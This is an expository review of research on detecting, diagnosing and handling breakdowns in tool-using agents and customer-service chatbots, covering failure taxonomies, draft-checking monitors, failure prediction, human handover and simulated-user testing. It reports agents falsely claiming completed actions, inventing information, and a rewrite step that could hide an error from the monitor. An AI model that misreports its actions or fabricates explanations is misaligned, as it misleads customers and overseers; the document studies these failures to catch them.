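Many agents now act through tools, programs that can look up an order or issue a refund. The agent's log shows what each tool returned, so a program that reads the log can sometimes determine things the conversation doesn't show, such as whether the agent changed a delivery address.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs by such agents. In each run, annotators looked for the critical failure, the first one from which the agent never recovered, and assigned it to one of nine categories. These include misreading a tool's output, departing from the plan, inventing information and lacking information the user had not supplied. On 30 runs that three people annotated independently, the average kappa was 0.89, far higher than for any of the schemes for chat errors, but annotating each shop conversation took about 20 minutes.

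AgentRx, their automatic method, first has a language model write checks based on the tools' specifications, any written company policy, and the run itself. For example, if the agent tells a customer there are 11 T-shirts to choose from, one check counts the T-shirts in the tool's output. The program records every failed check with its evidence, and GPT-5 uses this record to choose the critical step and its category.

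The table compares AgentRx with GPT-5 working without the checks, and with a program that always answers with the most common category.

| Agents | Failed runs | Most common category every time | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant serving a simulated customer (τ-bench) | 39 | 33.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Troubleshooters for cloud services (Flash) | 42 | 33.3% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
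| Web and file assistants (Magentic-One) | 44 | 34.1% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Agents from earlier studies | 45 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The checks help in all four groups, although the last column somewhat overstates AgentRx's performance because it uses whichever version did best on each group. With only 39 shop conversations, the 47.0% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. GPT-5 alone was no better than the simplest baseline on these conversations, which are the closest of the four groups to ordinary customer service.

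Disagreement between people can't fully explain poor automatic labels, because the annotators agreed almost completely about these categories and the best program still chose the wrong one for about half of the shop conversations. Part of the problem is separating causes from symptoms. In one run, an agent planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a file, when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked the agent, and AgentRx labeled the block as the cause of the failure rather than the earlier mistake.

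Accuracy also varied widely by error type. In the shop conversations, the version of AgentRx for which Barke and colleagues give a breakdown by category recognised every case of misread tool output, but none of the 13 cases in which the agent lacked information from the user, the most common cause of failure. The checks mostly test what the agent did, and failing to ask a question probably breaks no rule. This is a serious gap for conversational agents, because often the agent only had to ask for the missing detail.

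### Fewer and broader categories

Programs do better when there are only a few clearly different categories. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a later version of the same kind of test. It separated false successes, where the agent claims to have completed an action that never happened, from honest failures, where it admits that it can't help or transfers the customer. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 83.5% of the cases checked. Simple text rules, which look for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", agreed on 91.5%. But the rules set aside 21% of all failures as ambiguous, and they work only after another test has established that the task failed.

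*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used four error categories, including getting stuck midway and stopping at the wrong point. An automatic analyser matched the human label on 37 of 40 examples. The test was small, but the categories are easy to recognise from an agent's actions, without guessing what the agent misunderstood.

Programs can also score well with longer lists of error types, at least when they label a whole conversation, which is much easier than labelling a single turn. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified failed debates between language models. Their program's F1 against human labels for 200 debates was 0.91 for six broad categories and 0.84 for the finer types within them. But several labels could apply to each debate, and some applied to nearly all of them.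 For example, failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, so a program could assign that label every time and rarely be wrong.

### Using the labels

A program can mislabel many breakdowns and still rank the error types correctly, as long as its mistakes are spread fairly evenly across them. Suppose an agent has caused 500 breakdowns, of which 400 are ignored questions and 100 are contradictions. If the program labels 60% of each type correctly and mislabels the rest as the other type, it will report 280 ignored questions and 220 contradictions, which greatly understates the gap but preserves the order. If it recognises 40% of the ignored questions and 90% of the contradictions, it will report 170 ignored questions and 330 contradictions, and the developer will start with the less common problem.

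As with breakdown counts, a developer can correct for this by estimating the program's error rates on a hand-labelled sample. If $A$ is the true number of ignored questions, the second set of rates gives 0.4$A$ + 0.1(500 − $A$) = 170, so $A$ is 400. But this correction can't recover the count of a type that the program never assigns.

Forcing each failure into one category can distort the ranking as well. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool-using agents in Polish, sorted failures by fixed rules, with a priority order for those that fit several categories. For one model, reversing that order would have changed the category of 101 of 140 failures. Counting every type that applies avoids this, though the shares then add up to more than 100%.

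For a single agent, hand labelling may be enough. A random sample of 100 breakdowns gives the share of any error type to within about ten percentage points, not counting error from disagreements between annotators. That is usually enough to identify the most common type. Automatic labels are more useful for larger jobs, such as comparing many versions of an agent or finding more examples of a rare error for a person to read.

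Even imperfect groups of errors can lead to useful repairs. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) used a program to describe individual errors made by tool-using agents and then group similar descriptions, without a fixed list of error types. When they changed the agents to address these errors, scores for progress on the tasks rose by up to 8–10%. A developer can measure whether each change improves the agent even if the assigned error type is wrong.

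## Acting on a breakdown during a live conversation

Before the agent sends a reply, a detector can flag the draft so that another model writes a better one. Later in the conversation, it can flag that the whole exchange is likely to fail, so that the agent changes course or brings in a person. A false alarm about a draft usually leads to one unnecessary rewrite, but one about a whole conversation may take a member of staff away from a customer who needs help.

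### Holding back a reply

Ghassel and colleagues propose a design that works in four steps:

1. An assistant, such as Llama-3.3 70B, drafts a reply.
2. The monitor, the small model that they fine-tuned on challenge data, reads the history and the draft. It returns a label, a confidence and, optionally, a reason.
3. If the monitor raises a confident enough alarm, a larger model, such as Llama-3.1 405B, writes a new reply.
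4. The monitor checks the new reply, and the larger model can try again up to a fixed number of times.

The agent sends the draft if the monitor labels it 0 (no breakdown) or if the monitor's confidence is below a threshold, $T$. If $T$ is 0.7, a breakdown label with a confidence of 0.9 leads to a rewrite, but one with a confidence of 0.6 does not, and the user sees the suspect reply. The agent also sends a draft labeled 0 with a confidence of only 0.5. Ghassel and colleagues write that the design reserves the larger model for suspected breakdowns and cases of high uncertainty, but under this rule uncertain drafts always reach the user. A developer who wants to catch them could convert the label and confidence into one breakdown probability and apply the threshold to that.

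In the published formula, the larger model receives the history and the user's message, but not the rejected draft or the monitor's reason for rejecting it. A second attempt would therefore start from the same input as the first and, with randomness turned off, produce much the same reply. Passing on the reason would be an easy improvement, since the monitor can already write one.

Rewriting can also hide a fault. The furniture shop's chatbot, for example, told a customer that it had changed her delivery address to Mill Lane, then drafted a reply promising delivery to Park Road. The monitor should flag the contradiction. A larger model that sees only the conversation would probably replace "Park Road" with "Mill Lane" in the draft, and the monitor would pass the new reply because it matches the earlier one. If the order still lists Park Road, the customer gets no warning that the cot is going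 to the wrong house. The larger model needs access to the order system as well as the chat.

Ghassel and colleagues tested how well models detect breakdowns, but did not run the whole loop of detecting, rewriting and rechecking, so there is no evidence yet that the rewritten replies are better than the drafts. The monitor takes less than half a second per check, but when it flags a reply, the user also has to wait for the larger model and another check.

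### Where the 54% saving comes from

The paper's headline figure is a 54% cut in running costs. Ghassel and colleagues calculated it from Amazon's list prices in May 2025 and did not measure it in live use:

1. They assume a conversation of 15 turns, each adding 40 tokens from the user and 40 from the agent. The program resends the whole history every time, so turn $i$ involves $80i$ tokens, and the conversation involves 9,600.
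2. Adding the input and output prices together, 1,000 tokens cost \$0.00044 on the 8B monitor, \$0.00144 on the 70B assistant and \$0.0048 on the 405B model.
3. Running every turn on the 405B model costs 9.6 × \$0.0048 = \$0.0461.
4. With escalation, they charge 90% of the tokens to the assistant (\$0.0124), 10% to the 405B model (\$0.0046) and all of them to the monitor (\$0.0042), a total of \$0.0213.
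5. The saving is 1 − 0.0213/0.0461, or 54%.

Charging every token at both prices roughly doubles all the amounts, so it hardly affects the percentage. The percentage depends far more on which model the design is compared with. The same appendix puts the cost of running every turn on the 70B assistant alone at \$0.0138. The design costs 54% more than that, which is coincidentally the same percentage. A company that would otherwise use the largest model saves money, but one that already uses the 70B model pays extra for the protection.

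The calculation also leaves out the drafts that the monitor rejects, even though the assistant still has to write them. Including them lowers the saving to about 51%.

A bigger problem is the assumption that only 10% of turns go to the larger model. Ghassel and colleagues base this on 10% of turns being breakdowns, which would be right only if the monitor made no mistakes. Judging by its scores on the English challenge data, the monitor caught about 88% of the breakdowns and wrongly flagged about 30% of the sound turns. Out of 1,000 turns with 100 breakdowns, it would flag 88 breakdowns and 270 sound turns, sending 36% of turns to the larger model. The saving would shrink to about 25%, and the design would cost two and a half times as much as the 70B assistant alone. Raising $T$ would reduce the number of rewrites but let more bad replies through.

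### Few turns reveal that a conversation will fail

Baidya and colleagues built a system to decide whether a conversation is worth continuing, which checking drafts one at a time does not show. They trained it only on final outcomes, such as whether the support team resolved the customer's problem.

In the failed conversations studied, evidence of failure was sparse and usually came after the halfway point. Three language models rated the relevance of each turn. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, averaging at least 4 out of 5, while about two thirds to three quarters averaged 2 or less. In one failed support chat, the agent keeps asking for feedback about the product and recommends another support line while the customer waits for help with the original problem. Most turns look like routine customer service until the customer asks, "why would I need that?"

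The percentages depend on the counting rule. When Baidya and colleagues instead counted turns that at least two of the three models rated 4 or 5, the share rose to between 8% and 16%, and the first such turn came somewhat earlier in every dataset. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the conversations and runs without seeing the models' scores, and likewise found that telling turns were few and mostly late. But all the raters knew how each conversation ended, which makes it easier to pick out a turning point. In BETOLD, the dataset of phone-repair calls, the telling turns may also seem late because the record stops about when the caller gives up.

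The usual training method labels every opening portion of a failed conversation as a failure, which is a problem because most of those portions look much like the openings of successful ones.

### Giving the telling turns more weight

Baidya and colleagues therefore train two small networks to read each turn along with the turns before it. One network gives the turn a risk, $s_k$, between 0 and 1. The other gives it an attention score, $a_k$, for how much the turn should count. The prediction for the whole conversation is a weighted sum of the risks:

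$$r = \sum_k \pi_k s_k, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose a short conversation has three turns with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and attention scores of 0, 0 and 2:

| Turn | Risk | Attention score | $e^{a}$ | Weight | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Total | | | 9.39 | 1 | 0.74 |

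The unweighted mean of the three turns' risks is 0.4, so the two harmless turns would have hidden the alarming third one. Training compares only the weighted total with the conversation's outcome. If the conversation failed, giving the third turn more weight can reduce the error, but if similar turns occur in many successful conversations, the same change increases the error there. Over thousands of conversations, the weight should shift to turns that distinguish failures from successes.

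The weights depend on the complete conversation, which a live detector doesn't have. After two turns of the example, the formula would give each turn a weight of 0.5, but their final weights are 0.11. Another network therefore learns to predict each turn's final weight from the conversation so far. The detector multiplies this predicted weight by the turn's risk to get the turn's contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions so far.

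Used alone, these contributions give accurate but late alerts. On BETOLD, a detector based only on them reached 81.1% accuracy, but its scores imply that its most accurate alerts came, on average, at least 85% of the way through the call. Baidya and colleagues therefore combine them with the usual predictor trained on opening portions. A small final network takes that predictor's probability, the ten contributions and the elapsed time, and returns one probability of failure. Among conversations to which the usual predictor gave similar probabilities, those with larger contributions usually failed more often, so the contributions add information.

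### Alert now or wait?

A fixed threshold on this probability can trigger the alert, but Baidya and colleagues also train a stopping policy, a network that decides after every turn whether to alert or wait. It has a setting, $\alpha$, for the importance of accuracy compared with speed. In simplified form, the policy tries to minimise

$$\text{cost} = \alpha \times [\text{wrong verdict}] + (1 - \alpha) \times \frac{t}{T}$$

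Here the bracket is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, $t$ is the number of turns before the policy stops, and $T$ is the length of a fairly long conversation in the dataset. (This $T$ is not the confidence threshold in the escalation design.) If the policy never alerts, that counts as predicting that the conversation will succeed.

Suppose $T$ is 20. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for a wrong verdict and 0.01 for each turn of waiting. Waiting ten more turns is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong verdict by more than 12.5 percentage points. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the same wait has to lower it by more than 50 points.

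The policy can stop early only by alerting, so it is penalized for waiting even when a conversation is going well. In a 20-turn conversation with $\alpha$ below about 0.5, a false alarm on the first turn incurs a smaller penalty than staying silent to the end. The useful values of $\alpha$ are therefore the higher ones, and Baidya and colleagues used mostly those in training.

The policy first learns to imitate a threshold rule, then improves by trial and error on recorded conversations. It receives the probability of failure and a numerical summary of the conversation. One trained policy covers every setting of $\alpha$, so a company could get earlier alerts during an outage by lowering $\alpha$, without retraining. Higher settings led to later alerts on all five datasets.

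### How accurate the warnings are

The table gives each method's best accuracy over all the thresholds or settings Baidya and colleagues tried. The "same answer" column is the share of the more common outcome in each dataset. The last column shows results for their prompted GPT-5.2 detector.

| Dataset | Same answer every time | Simple predictor | Combined predictor | Combined, with learned policy | GPT-5.2 monitor |
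|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support chats | 50.2% | 69.5% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| BETOLD calls | 66.7% | 68.9% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 53.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Software agent using apps (AppWorld) | 59.8% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Software agent doing simulated housework (ALFWorld) | 67.4% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |

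Giving more weight to the most informative turns helped most in the customer-support chats and the phone calls, with gains of about 11 points each. On BETOLD, the simple predictor was hardly better than never alerting. The gains for the two software agents were much smaller, and the donation figures are uncertain because the test set had only 102 conversations.

These accuracies don't account for when the alerts came, and a correct alert on the last turn is of little use. The learned policy's main advantage on BETOLD is timing. Its accuracy was only a point higher than the threshold rule's, but it scored 0.584 on a combined measure of accuracy and earliness, compared with 0.511 for the rule. When the researchers removed the conversation summary from the policy's input, its combined score fell to 0.411, below the rule's, so the policy seems to rely on what is happening in the call as well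 as on the risk.

The full system beat GPT-5.2 on every dataset, but it practically tied with Gemini 3 Pro on the support chats and did slightly worse than Gemini on both software agents. A company without past conversations to learn from could therefore start with a prompted model.

The drawback is that GPT-5.2 is more expensive and slower. On BETOLD, each GPT-5.2 verdict cost about one cent and took 2.9 seconds, while the small system's cost \$0.0000083 and took 0.04 seconds. Across the five datasets, GPT-5.2 was 1,103 to 3,749 times as expensive and took 31 to 106 times as long. At two cents a verdict, checking every turn of a typical 53-turn support chat would cost about a dollar.

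The researchers calculated the small system's cost from the time each verdict took on a graphics processor rented at \$0.80 an hour, excluding training and idle time. A company with few calls would pay for many idle hours, but the same \$0.80 would pay for only about 80 GPT-5.2 verdicts on BETOLD, enough for three to four calls. The small system is therefore cheaper to run on all but the quietest phone lines. The difference in speed matters less because a monitor can run while the conversation continues.

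### Asking, correcting and apologising

Baidya and colleagues did not test what should happen after an alert. The right response depends on the fault. In the insurance calls that Miah and colleagues studied, the clearest breakdowns included 34 turns where the agent went silent, 23 where it interrupted and 31 where it skipped a required step. Apologising and asking the person to repeat something makes sense after a missed or interrupted answer, but it doesn't fix a skipped step. In that case, the agent has to go back and ask the question it left out.

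When a conversation breaks down, asking the user for the missing information may work better than asking them to rephrase. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with some friction. Only 0.8% of conversations involved starting again. The attempts most often led to a productive outcome when users cleared up an ambiguity (67.1%) or made a repair, such as correcting the AI's output or supplying more evidence of what they meant (61.8%). Rewording the same request was less successful. An agent could therefore ask "Do you mean the delivery on Friday or the one on Monday?" instead of "Sorry, could you rephrase that?" However, the study observed what users chose to do, and they may reword a request mainly when they cannot tell what went wrong, which would make those cases harder from the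 start.

A chatbot can also apologise when it corrects a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave a cause, such as an overlooked time-zone difference, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused. Participants generally preferred explanations. They favoured empathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to solve problems in a team, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

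Every apology in the study came with the same successful correction, and participants judged on behalf of a fictional user. The results therefore concern how an agent words an apology after it has solved the problem, and an apology without a correction might not help at all. A live agent often can't tell why it made a mistake, and if it invents a cause because people like explanations, it adds a false statement to the original mistake.

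Explanation and sympathy can also go together. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarises a study of people and robots by Kim and colleagues, in which apologetic responses raised trust and explanatory ones improved understanding. Explanations alone could seem cold, and combining them with apologies worked best. The furniture shop's system could admit that the two replies gave different addresses, apologise for the worry so close to the birth, and confirm the address from the order record.

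These remedies are mostly meant to restart a stalled task. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* points out that they are poorly suited to conversations where no task has stalled but the person feels dismissed. For example, if someone mentions a bereavement and receives a list of coping tips, a clearer list would not make them feel less dismissed.

### Handing over to a person

When the agent cannot repair the conversation itself, it can call in a human. The best evidence on this comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Some customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, while others handled all their chats themselves. An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the supervisor when a request was beyond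 the agent's abilities or a customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in unprompted.

The table compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from start to finish. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
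|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm found a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor decided to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

People could rescue chats that the agent couldn't handle, though it took extra time. They did much worse when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration, which tended to happen late in the chat. In these takeovers, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy as in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of recovery and gave up. Pay may also have contributed. Workers were paid for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality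 bonus for other work, so they earned no more for a long argument with an angry customer than for a quick fix.

The figures do not prove that late takeover caused the bad results, because the experiment randomized which workers were assigned to the AI agent, not which customers became frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but could not match them on how angry a customer was going to become. Everyone in the frustrated group had therefore become unhappy, while the comparison group probably includes many contented customers.

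Ratings are especially hard to interpret. Customers gave almost equally low ratings when the agent finished the chat alone, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Many may just have disliked talking to the agent. Only 17% of chats in the experiment received a rating, and at that rate the frustrated group would have about 160 ratings. The increase in repeat contacts is better evidence that customers in that group still had a problem.

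Miah and colleagues measured how far each model's first alarm was from the real breakdown, because a person who takes over many turns too soon has nothing to correct, and another call may need help in the meantime. A person who does take over early should at least receive the detector's reason for the alarm and the turns that triggered it.

The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) limits unnecessary handovers by counting the clarifications and requests for a person so far. It resets the counts when the customer moves to another kind of problem. A language model can propose a handover, but the agent applies fixed rules to these counts to decide whether to make it. This prevents a single word from triggering a transfer, such as "human" when a customer asks whether a wig is made of human hair. However, rules that require several failed clarifications could delay the handover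 until the customer is angry.

Letting a language model decide when to hand a conversation to a person has its own risks. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, where they could act on their own prediction or pass the case to a person. Some models overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it. They also had different confidence thresholds for acting, so replacing an agent's model could change how many customers reach a person even if the instructions stay the same.

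The study's framework compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a person's time. In a conversation, it also matters whether the person can still rescue it. If $p$ is the probability of failure, $q$ the chance that a person would prevent it, $c_w$ the cost of a failed conversation and $c_\ell$ the cost of the person's time, a handover is worthwhile when

$$p \times q \times c_w > c_\ell$$

Suppose a failed booking costs a company £30 and having staff take over a conversation costs £6. If staff could rescue every conversation, the company should hand over whenever the probability of failure exceeds 20%. If they can rescue only half, the threshold rises to 40%.

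A person's chance of rescuing a conversation probably falls as the customer becomes more frustrated, so waiting until the detector gives a higher probability of failure can be a mistake. Suppose each failure costs £30. After five turns, the detector gives a 50% probability of failure, and a person could prevent 70% of such failures. A handover then saves 0.5 × 0.7 × £30 = £10.50 on average, for £6 of staff time. Ten turns later, the detector gives an 80% probability, but a person could prevent only 30% of failures, so a handover saves £7.20 on average, less than the earlier one. A company can estimate its actual rescue rates by handing over a random half of the conversations that trigger an alert at each stage and comparing their outcomes with those of the other half.

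## Testing and evaluating an agent with a breakdown detector

Developers can find many of an agent's faults before release by using a language model to simulate the user and running a breakdown detector on the resulting conversations. ChatChecker, a testing tool by Mayr and colleagues, automates most of this work. Their experiments show that a raw count of breakdowns can be misleading because it depends on the length of the conversations, the behaviour of the simulated users and the detector's mistakes.

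### The test procedure

1. **Describe the agent.** The developer writes a short file stating what the agent does, what it cannot do and how long users' messages usually are. Without the note that the Cambridge tourist agent knows nothing about hotel rooms, simulated users kept asking about them, and those questions could have dominated the results.
2. **Generate personas.** A language model invents users, each with a background, a personality, a way of talking and a task. One standard persona is a software engineer who wants a hotel and a dinner place for a weekend trip and dislikes small talk. A difficult one, "Ava the Sarcastic Traveler", buries her requests in jokes.
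3. **Simulate conversations.** GPT-4o plays each persona one message at a time and ends the conversation when it is finished or going nowhere.
4. **Run the detector.** It checks every agent turn and gives a reason and error types for each turn it flags.
5. **Review the flagged turns.** A person discards false alarms and looks for the cause of each real breakdown.
6. **Fix the agent and repeat.** Using the same personas again makes it easier to attribute a change in the results to the fix.

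Mayr and colleagues read some of the flagged turns and confirmed that these included relevant breakdowns. They report no repairs, so their experiments do not show how much the procedure improves an agent.

### Cooperative and difficult users

The tests covered two agents, a booking agent and a goal-setting assistant. The booking agent is AutoTOD, the Cambridge tourist agent, which runs on GPT-4 Turbo. The goal-setting assistant runs on GPT-4o and helps a user turn a vague wish into a specific goal with a first step. Each kind of simulated user had five runs of ten conversations with an agent. The simulated users for the booking agent included an older simulator that imitates cooperative users from recorded conversations.

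The table gives averages per run of ten conversations. The share of turns flagged follows from the two columns before it.

| Agent | Simulated users | Agent turns | Turns flagged | Share flagged | Conversations with a flag | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Older simulator | 64.8 | 19.4 | 30% | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Booking | Standard personas | 90.6 | 22.6 | 25% | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Booking | Difficult personas | 109.4 | 25.2 | 23% | 9.2 | 4.0 |
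| Goal-setting | Standard personas | 159.4 | 4.2 | 2.6% | 3.8 | 0 |
| Goal-setting | Difficult personas | 228.2 | 30.8 | 13.5% | 6.6 | 0 |

The goal-setting assistant did worse with difficult personas. Flagged turns rose from 4.2 to 30.8 per run, and since the conversations were only 43% longer, the share of turns flagged rose fivefold. Conversations with at least one flagged turn averaged about one with standard personas and nearly five with difficult personas, so the assistant seems to have had trouble recovering once something went wrong.

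Some of those flags may not reflect mistakes by the assistant. If a simulated user refuses to name a goal, the assistant has little choice but to ask again, and the detector may flag the second question as repetition. Mayr and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may include false alarms but do not estimate how many.

For the booking agent, the total rose from 19.4 with the older simulator to 25.2 with difficult personas. But the agent also took 69% more turns, so the share of turns flagged fell from 30% to 23%. The total was only 2.6 higher than with standard personas, well within the variation between runs. Mayr and colleagues conclude that difficult personas trigger breakdowns more effectively. For this agent, that is true per conversation but not per turn.

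A longer conversation gives the agent more chances to fail, which inflates the total number of breakdowns. But a breakdown can itself lengthen a conversation, for instance when the user has to repeat a booking request, and the extra turns then lower the rate of breakdowns per turn. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should look at both figures, along with the share of users who achieved their goal.

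Crashes are better evidence that difficult users exposed more faults in the booking agent, since nobody needs a detector to notice one. The agent crashed in 20 of 50 conversations with difficult personas, 8 of 50 with standard ones and 3 of 50 with the older simulator. The cause was GPT-4 Turbo producing output in an invalid format. (The paper's text puts the crash rate with difficult personas at more than two thirds, but its own table gives 40%.)

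### Automatic ratings

ChatChecker also has GPT-4o rate each conversation from 1 to 5. Mayr and colleagues compared these ratings with people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for 125 casual chats but only 0.22 to 0.27 for three sets of 100 task-oriented conversations. With 100 conversations, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.43, so a developer may learn almost nothing from the ratings about which customers were satisfied.

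GPT-4o rated both agents lower when the users were difficult. Given the weak correlations, this result adds little to what the breakdown counts show. A rater may also mark a conversation down because the user was rude, even if the agent handled the rudeness as well as possible.

### When one model is user, agent and judge

GPT-4o simulated the user, judged the turns and ran the goal-setting assistant, while the booking agent used an earlier model from the same company. This makes the test partly circular. If the assistant accepts "get fitter" as a specific goal, the simulated user may accept it too and the judge may not flag it, because all three roles apply the same standard of what counts as specific. A judge from another model family might catch the error, and a person who wanted a training plan certainly would.

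However, changing the model that plays the user is unlikely to make the simulation realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models than with people, whichever company the models came from.

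The simulated customers were too easy to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of messages from human customers. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by about half the rating scale.

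Engineers at the ride-hailing company Lyft had the same experience with their support agent. *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) reports a pass rate above 90% with a patient, polite user simulator. The scores fell after the engineers fine-tuned the simulator on the language of real Lyft users, who were often frustrated and unwilling to explain themselves, but Ung and Sharma do not say by how much.

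Instructing a model to be difficult is an easier remedy, but the simulated user may behave unrealistically. In pilot tests, Deng and colleagues found that simulated users given only a persona often became hostile immediately or showed no change in emotion, so they added a schedule of rising emotion. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings. It made some of the simulator's habits more like people's, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Fine-tuning does not guarantee improvement either, since four simulators that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored below most of the general models.

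Simulated users also make mistakes that no agent could overcome, such as inventing the details needed to verify an account. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports that two people with customer-service expertise checked 194 simulated conversations for such errors and found them in only four. A developer can check a small sample the same way, and should remove affected conversations before counting the agent's breakdowns.

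Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. If people and simulators rank two versions of an agent differently, the developer should trust the people's ranking.

### Correcting a raw breakdown rate

Even with realistic users, a developer has to correct the share of flagged turns for the detector's mistakes. If $p$ is the true breakdown rate, $R$ the detector's recall and $F$ its false positive rate, the observed rate is

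$$o = R\,p + F\,(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{o - F}{R - F}$$

Evaluators can correct a detector's reported breakdown rate with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models. Suppose a detector catches 80% of breakdowns and wrongly flags 10% of sound turns. If it flags 17% of all turns, the corrected breakdown rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

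For ChatChecker's booking agent, the only published error rates come from old chatbots. On the English DBDC5 data, the detector's recall was 0.82 and its false positive rate 0.61. With difficult personas, it flagged 23% of the booking agent's turns, so the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.23 - 0.61}{0.82 - 0.61} \approx -1.8$$

A breakdown rate of minus 180% is impossible, so the error rates must be wrong for this agent. If the detector flagged 61% of sound turns and 82% of breakdowns, it would flag at least 61% of any agent's turns, but it flagged far fewer of this agent's.

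The English scores may be faulty, since GPT-4o did much better on apparently the same turns in another study. The Japanese scores, a recall of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.15, give the booking agent a plausible breakdown rate of about 11%, but they also fail for the goal-setting assistant. Its observed rates of 2.6% and 13.5% are both below the 15% false positive rate, so its corrected rates are again negative. The detector evidently raised fewer false alarms on that assistant than on the old Japanese chatbots.

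*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proves that the correction still works when the base rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. They often don't. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error. In the notation used here, if the detector's actual rates on the new agent are $R^*$ and $F^*$, the corrected rate is off by

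$$\frac{p\,(R^* - R) + (1 - p)(F^* - F)}{R - F}$$

Suppose two versions of an agent both break down on 10% of turns. On the old version, the detector has the recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10% from the earlier example. The new version writes longer replies, which raise the false positive rate to 15% but leave recall unchanged. The formula gives an error of (0.9 × 0.05)/0.7, or 6.4 percentage points. The developer would conclude that the update had raised the breakdown rate from 10% to about 16%, although the true rate had not changed.

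Long conversations could cause a similar problem. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three model judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the only cause of this drop. But difficult personas produce longer conversations, so a detector's error rates with standard personas may not hold for difficult ones.

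The correction is also sensitive to error when $R - F$ is small, because it divides any error in the observed rate by $R - F$. At 0.21, the English figure, a one-point error becomes almost five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking $R - F$ for each model before comparing two of them. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, $R - F$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

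### Measuring error rates on the agent's own logs

The solution is to have people label some of the agent's own turns, including turns that the detector did not flag. Suppose an agent took 10,000 turns last month and the detector flagged 1,500 of them. The developer picks 200 flagged and 400 unflagged turns at random, no more than one from any conversation, and asks people to label them with the whole preceding conversation in view. The results might look like this:

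| | Turns in the log | Turns labelled | Breakdowns among these | Estimated breakdowns in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 8,500 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 255 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 92 | 855 |

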